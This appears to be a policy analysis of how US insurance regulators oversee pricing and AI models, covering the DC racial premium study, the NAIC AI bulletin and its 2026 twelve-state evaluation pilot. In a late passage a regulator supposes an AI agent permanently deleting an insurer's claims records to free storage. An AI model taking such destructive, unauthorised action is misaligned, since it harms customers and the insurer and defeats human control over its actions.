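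Mistakes in guessing race can exaggerate a price gap when they are related to price. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 in one neighborhood and $700 in another. It has equal numbers of Black and white customers, with four-fifths of the Black customers in the first neighborhood and four-fifths of the white customers in the second. Black customers pay $940 on average and white customers pay $760, a gap of $180. Labeling everyone in the first neighborhood Black and everyone in the second white would produce a gap of $300. This is a particular risk where insurers use address to set prices, because the analyst also uses it to guess race. DC does not allow insurers to price by territory.

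The law firm Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) objects that BIFSG would introduce "a significant error rate" into Colorado's tests. That is a good reason to report how much the results depend on the labels and to be wary of a fixed 5 percent threshold, but a weaker reason not to test at all, since random errors usually hide a gap. New York mentions an earlier version of the method that doesn't use first names, but it doesn't endorse any method or expect insurers to collect more data.

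### What the District of Columbia found

The DC study is a rare test on the records of a whole market. The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2024) collected data from all 23 insurers that sold personal car insurance in the city from 2019 to 2021. The main analysis used policies with one car and one driver, 64 percent of the total. The consulting firm ORCAA, which had also helped Colorado carry out its law, inferred race with BIFSG.

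Drivers labeled Black paid an average of $1,031 a year and those labeled white $705, a gap of $326. The gap fell only to $271 when ORCAA used linear regression to control for age, driving record, sex, marital status, coverage limits, the age of the car, any earlier lapse in coverage and a few other factors.

The $271 figure does not measure unfair discrimination. The department allowed a factor as a control if the factor had a rational explanation, in the NAIC's sense, or if the department did not expect it to be strongly correlated with race. The department had no data on credit scores, home ownership or the value of the car, and too little information to evaluate make and model. Some of the $271 could therefore come from more expensive cars, which would not generally be considered bias, and some could come from credit scores, whose use is disputed.

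The results for losses point the other way. ORCAA could link premiums to claims for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020:

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 0.60 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 0.43 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 0.38 |
| White | $710 | $256 | 0.36 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers but had 2.38 times the losses. By the loss ratio test, white drivers were overcharged. Some difference in loss ratios is normal, because an insurer's fixed expenses are a larger share of a small premium. But fixed expenses cancel out in the dollar difference between the two groups' premiums, and Black drivers paid $314 more for $355 more in losses. Lowering Black drivers' premiums would narrow the gap in prices but widen the gap in loss ratios.

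The department wrote that it did not believe race was "an attribute of increased risk" and that there was no evidence that Black drivers were more accident-prone. The second statement seems to conflict with its own finding that Black drivers made more than twice as many claims, unless it refers only to how people drive, which the study had no data on. Claims also depend on factors other than driving. The department suggested that wealthier drivers more often have off-street parking and better roads, and can pay for small repairs without making a claim.

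It set no limit on how large a gap was acceptable. It proposed, but did not design, a "balancing test" that would weigh how much a factor improves the prediction of claims against how far it acts as a proxy for race. It also considered remedies outside insurance pricing, such as subsidies or tax credits. It found that agents gave lower quotes than other sales channels and that Black customers were less likely to get their quotes from agents, a pattern that had little to do with models.

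### Where advocates, insurers and actuaries disagree

Consumer advocates object most to pricing factors unrelated to driving. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) criticized the use of credit history, education and occupation. In a release from the Consumer Federation of America (2021), Chuck Bell, programs director at Consumer Reports, predicted that insurers would have to prove that their pricing did not discriminate against "otherwise good drivers". Without an official test, Colorado's car insurers have not yet had to prove this.

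Bell's phrase describes what the loss ratio test leaves out. A careful driver in group A can be overcharged even if the group as a whole pays a fair price. The advocates also complain that these factors penalize people for their economic status, but that goes beyond Colorado's law, which doesn't list income as a protected characteristic.

Loss ratios have another weakness as evidence. According to a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, a variable correlated with loss ratios is related to an insurer's profits and not necessarily to the chance of an accident. This is true because a high ratio can mean that the premium was too low. But this weakness does not explain the DC result, because Black drivers' losses were also higher in dollars.

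Insurers deny that a gap in average premiums shows bias. NAMIC called the DC study's methodology flawed and said it "simply does not support" a finding of unfair discrimination. NAMIC is right under the cost test, but the department had not set out to apply that test. Life insurers objected to the burden of Colorado's approach. Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers called it "extremely prescriptive" and said the draft rules appeared unworkable, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*.

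The American Academy of Actuaries supported Colorado's effort in 2023 but later disputed its method. When the state asked for car insurance data, the Academy argued in *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) that unfair discrimination "cannot be determined by analyzing premium independent from losses". That fits Colorado's definition, which mentions losses. It fits New York's definition less well, because in New York a difference in losses can justify a gap but doesn't end the search for a better model.

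The Academy also warned that combining insurers' data would be difficult. One company may use a factor of 0.80 for customers with a certain characteristic and 1.00 for everyone else, while another uses 1.00 and 1.25. Both give the first group a 20% discount relative to everyone else, but an analyst who compared the factors directly would think the second company charged more. The analyst also has to match the dates of premiums and claims, because a six-month policy that starts near the end of the study period will have premiums in the data but few of its claims.

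The Casualty Actuarial Society has published research on these questions since 2022 without choosing one test. Mosley and Wenman (2022) examined ways to define and measure fairness in predictive models and to reduce bias in *Methods for Quantifying Discriminatory Effects on Protected Classes in Insurance*. A task force of the society wrote in *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing* (2025) that the industry's views of fairness were evolving beyond the traditional cost test. These papers are research, so they do not bind actuaries as the profession's standards do. An actuary who signs a rate filing can still rely on the cost test unless state law demands more.

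## Examining the insurer's whole AI program: the 2026 twelve-state pilot

A rate reviewer sees one model at a time, and only if the model affects a price the insurer has to file. Insurers also use models to detect fraud, settle claims and choose whom to advertise to, and these don't normally appear in a rate filing. Insurance departments can review them by examining the company. A market conduct examination covers how an insurer treats its customers, and a financial examination covers whether it can pay its claims. In 2026 twelve states tried out a common set of questions about how an insurer manages all its AI.

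### The model bulletin of 2023

The pilot's questions build on a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted on December 4, 2023, and that each insurance department can issue to insurers under its own name. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written program for its AI systems (an AIS program) that includes general guidelines, a governance structure, risk management and internal controls, and oversight of vendors. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) described its version as setting guidelines for how insurers develop, acquire and use AI, and telling them which documents it may request in an examination.

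The NAIC's bulletin "carries no authority", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. A state that issues it relies on laws it already has. *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI* (Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera, 2024) notes that Connecticut's department stressed its power to regulate AI through existing statutes. To penalize an insurer, a department would therefore cite a law such as the ban on unfair discrimination rather than the bulletin.

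About half the states have adopted the NAIC's model AI bulletin. Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, put the number at 25 in June 2026, according to minutes in the July packet of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The states' versions differ; Connecticut, for example, requires an annual certification that the NAIC's text does not, as Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) points out.

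The NAIC deliberately left bias and harm undefined and wrote about "adverse consumer outcomes" instead. An outcome counts as adverse only if the AI's decision hurts the consumer in a way that violates standards the insurance department already enforces. This doesn't help an insurer that is unsure whether a price is unfair, because the insurer must answer that question before it can apply the definition. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) reports that consumer advocates called the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance". Josh Hershman, Connecticut's insurance commissioner, said in an interview hosted by the software company Zinnia that the ambiguous word "testing" in the bulletin keeps insurers from acting.

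### The four exhibits

An NAIC working group drafted the questions as the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. It later renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about their purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), which says the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Departments can choose whether to use it. Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, which the NAIC planned to release for comment in September 2026, has four parts.

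| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in 13 areas of its business, and an inventory of models with the risk level it gives each one |
| B | Its AIS program, including who runs it, what the board hears about it, and how the insurer tests its own models and its vendors' |
| C | For each high-risk model, the version, the date it went into use, who built it, its limitations, how and when the insurer last tested it, and any action regulators have taken over it |
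| D | Which of 24 listed types of data its models use, such as aerial images, income or voice analysis, and which vendors supply them |

A department would usually start with Exhibit A and can stop there if the insurer uses little AI or only low-risk AI. Exhibit B comes as a checklist or a set of open questions, one of which is whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced an AI system.

In Exhibit A, the insurer counts models with a "direct consumer impact" separately from those with a material effect on its finances. Whether a model has a direct consumer impact depends partly on how much it leaves to a person:

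- *Automation* involves no human intervention. An example would be software that denies a claim.
- *Augmentation* suggests an answer to a person who decides, as when software recommends a denial to an adjuster.
- *Support* provides information without suggesting a decision, as when software summarizes a medical record.

Only the first two count, and only if the output could create "final consumer outcomes" such as a premium, a refusal of coverage or a denied claim. The boundary is less clear in practice because a summary that omits an important fact can change the adjuster's decision as much as a recommendation can.

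The NAIC includes ratemaking in its definition of direct consumer impact, so a GBM that sets prices plainly qualifies. The classification is less clear when an insurer keeps a GBM as its internal "source of truth" and approximates it with a table for the rating plan. The NAIC treats the definition as less applicable to internal analytics that don't materially affect the outcome for a specific consumer. This GBM affects prices through the table, so it ought to count, but an insurer might classify it as internal. If the insurer lists it, the department learns about a model that appears in no filing.

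The NAIC also lists price optimization as an example of ratemaking, and retention modeling as an example of underwriting. An insurer with a model like Allstate's would have difficulty justifying leaving that model out of the inventory.

### Whether GLMs are covered

On September 17, 2026, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot. The NAIC's documents show a narrower change, because the 2023 bulletin's definition of AI already included machine learning. Insurers didn't know how simple a model could be and still be covered by the questions. In June, Lindsey Stephani of the trade group NAMIC had asked whether predictive models and rules-based models were in scope. Coral Manning of Wisconsin, who reported on the pilot to the working group, replied that the states were still collecting comments.

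Version 5.0 makes clear that GLMs are covered. The NAIC describes them as a machine learning technique and warns that they too can cause unfair discrimination. Exhibit A now has separate columns for GLMs, generative or agentic AI, and all other models, which would include GBMs. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps without human input at each one.

Separate columns can also reduce the number of questions. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes, explains that a department may limit its later questions if an insurer uses only one type of AI. A car insurer that prices entirely with GLMs would have to report them, which the NAIC's earlier survey did not require, but the department could then decide not to ask more about them.

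The change probably had little effect on the pilot. States began sending questions from earlier versions in March, and the pilot was due to end in the same month version 5.0 went out for comment.

Model counts can mislead. Suppose a car insurer sells six types of coverage and builds two GLMs for each, one for the number of claims and one for their size. It reports 12 models. A competitor that sells the same coverages but uses one model for each to predict the cost per car reports six, although its pricing is no simpler or safer. The inventory is more useful because it describes what each model does. An insurer that already has one can offer it in place of Exhibit A.

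### What the pilot has found so far

The twelve states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Each picked its own companies and could change the questions. Some used the questions in an examination they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. By June 1 every state had sent its questions or was preparing to, and at least one had reached Exhibit C. The regulators held calls nearly every week and took training in data science, compliance and governance.

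The published results cover the pilot's questions rather than the insurers. States found that they needed to define materiality more tightly and to separate an AI program from a governance program. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told the working group that the drafters sometimes used "model" and "system" interchangeably. Companies had also told her that some questions meant for financial examinations seemed to be about consumer protection. Nicole Crockett of Florida called the pilot effective and credited the collaboration between states.

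The June and August minutes don't include the number of companies that answered, the number of models they listed, or any mention of a model that broke the law. It is too early to tell whether these examinations find problems that rate reviewers miss.

A presentation in the August 31 packet of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) offers some evidence about the answers regulators can expect. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said that when he asks companies about governance, the most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He learns mostly from conversations, not documents. He thought a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process, and he thought a monitoring dashboard was weak evidence if it never led to change. Under version 5.0, insurers have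 to discuss human involvement and how they resolve errors, but the NAIC doesn't ask for an example of either.

The working group planned to release version 6.0 in October and to consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting, so the September text was still a draft.

### Objections from insurers

Trade groups for most of the industry sent a joint letter on December 5, 2025, before the pilot began. They complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, that it had no set length, and that states could apparently penalize companies for what they disclosed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

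In response to the second complaint, the regulators published a timeline that ran from March to September. The plan, NAIC (2026), also noted that the pilot did not prevent states from taking other regulatory action on AI, so it probably did not reassure anyone worried about penalties. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, described a request as partly "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could affect what examiners look at later. That seems right, because a department that learned of an unlawful model in a pilot could hardly ignore it. Insurers therefore had reason to treat the questions as a real examination.

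Life insurers wrote in ACLI's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025) that they wanted a simpler, more targeted tool. Version 5.0 partly meets this request. The NAIC tells departments to ask only the questions a limited examination needs, and to set a materiality threshold or accept the insurer's own.

Duplicate requests are a particular problem for a group of insurers that operates in all twelve states, and Manning said the states coordinated to avoid them. Under version 5.0, an insurer can also point to answers it has given any other state, and the department may accept them if they are still current, but doesn't have to. A department can also start a second inquiry of its own. In November, California's department asked insurers for information about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop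 Planned* (2026).

Insurance departments promise to keep insurers' answers confidential as far as state law allows, and the NAIC tells them to cite the relevant statute when they request the information. This addresses the fear of publication but doesn't fully address the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's objection, reported in Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States*, that broad questions could put health insurers in breach of confidentiality agreements with their AI vendors. Exhibits C and D still call for vendors' names. The NAIC's proposed vendor registry might ease the conflict by letting regulators put some questions to vendors directly.

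### Changes after approval

A rate review ends with a decision, but a model can become less accurate afterward. This is called model drift. Suppose an insurer's approved GBM predicts collision costs of $600 a year for electric cars and $500 for others, and both figures are correct at the time. Two years later, repairs to electric cars have become more expensive:

| | Share of customers | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
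|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 10% | $600 | $780 |
| Other cars | 90% | $500 | $500 |
| All cars | 100% | $510 | $528 |

The overall prediction is only about 3 percent too low, which an insurer might dismiss as a bad year. For electric cars it is 23 percent too low, so differences in price no longer match differences in cost. Nobody could have found this error in the original filing. The insurer must state in Exhibit C when it last tested the model and how it monitors performance. If the last test came before the model went into use, the examiner has a good reason to ask for newer results by type of car.

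The examiner can also compare the version number and start date in Exhibit C with the approved filing. If the department approved version 3 and the insurer is running version 4, the examiner needs an explanation of what changed. Matching version numbers don't prove that customers paid the approved prices, though, so the examiner would still have to recalculate some premiums.

Prices can change even if the insurer leaves its model alone, for example when a vendor outage puts customers in an "unknown" class. Imsirovic warned that a weakness in one vendor's product could affect many insurers at once, while each insurer sees only its own dependence on that vendor. A department that collected Exhibit D from several companies could notice that they all relied on the same vendor.

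He also argued that approving a model may not be the same as approving how a company uses it. He cited tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave language models ten times the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59 percent without retraining. A pricing GBM doesn't behave like this, but an insurer might use a language model to read inspection reports and label each roof "good" or "poor". Rewording the model's instructions could change the labels of thousands of roofs without changing the factors in the rating plan.

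### What an examiner cannot judge from the answers

In these exhibits, an insurer describes how it tests its models, but the department does not test them itself. The Coldplay surcharge in the NAIC staff's invented filing passed three statistical tests, so an insurer with a similar model could truthfully report that it had validated the model. Exhibit D might show that the company used purchase records, but a reviewer would still have to read the rating plan to find the surcharge and ask the insurer for a reason.

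Insurers also set their own criteria for which models are high-risk. An insurer that rates its pricing GBM as "moderate" might never complete Exhibit C for it. The inventory in Exhibit A partly guards against this because it shows the rating the insurer gave each model before accounting for its controls, and a department can disagree with that rating.

The materiality threshold is a more serious weakness. The NAIC defines materiality as a dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. That makes sense for judging whether a company can pay its claims, but not whether it treats customers fairly. Suppose an insurer uses a $5 million threshold and one of its models overcharges 2,000 customers by $500 each. The total is $1 million, so the insurer could leave the model out if it applied the threshold to the whole of Exhibit A. A department concerned about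 fairness should ask for every model with a direct consumer impact, whatever the amount.

The NAIC doesn't set a test for unfair discrimination. The insurer describes whatever testing it has done, and any numerical standard has to come from state rules, such as those Colorado is still writing.

Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative to the NAIC, described what he called the "nobody home" issue, in which responsibility is split between business units and vendors, and a customer can't find anyone who knows enough about the system to fix a mistake. An examination of policies and procedures could easily miss this problem. The checklist requires an insurer to show how it tracks and addresses complaints about AI, but an examiner would learn more by following a few of those complaints to the end.

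### Connecticut's proposal

Connecticut has proposed requiring insurers to conduct ongoing testing of the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, December 4, 2026). This would go further than the NAIC's exhibits, which the drafters did not intend as new requirements for an insurer's program. How much it helps will depend on whether the state specifies which tests to run and how often. Otherwise, insurers will have the same difficulty with the word "testing" that Hershman described.

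The proposal could affect some prices, although it doesn't target pricing by name. The NAIC counts assigning customers to tiers as underwriting, and the tier often determines the premium.

Being able to halt an AI system matters most when the system is an agent. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada said an employee can correct false information that a chatbot gives a customer, but an insurer might not recover if an AI agent permanently deletes its claims records to free up storage. Mary Block of Vermont compared overseeing such agents to supervising a nonhuman employee and wanted insurers to plan for shutting an agent down. Imsirovic said most insurers' agents were still in early pilots or doing low-stakes work.

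An insurer that switched off a faulty GBM pricing model would still need a lawful way to calculate premiums. Insurers generally have to charge the rates they have filed, so it would probably have to file a replacement. In a prior approval state, it would also have to wait for the regulator's decision.

### Federal attempts to limit state AI rules

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and it threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding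 money under the order, and that Congress had stalled on a federal law.

State insurance rules have protection from federal override that most state AI laws lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal statute does not override a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. An executive order cannot change that. If Congress passed a general ban on state AI laws, rate laws and Colorado's insurance rules would probably survive it, but a ban that named insurance could override them. The protection is weaker for a state's general AI law that also covers insurers. The Act also doesn't clearly prevent the federal government from withholding grants, which would put pressure on a state without overriding its laws.
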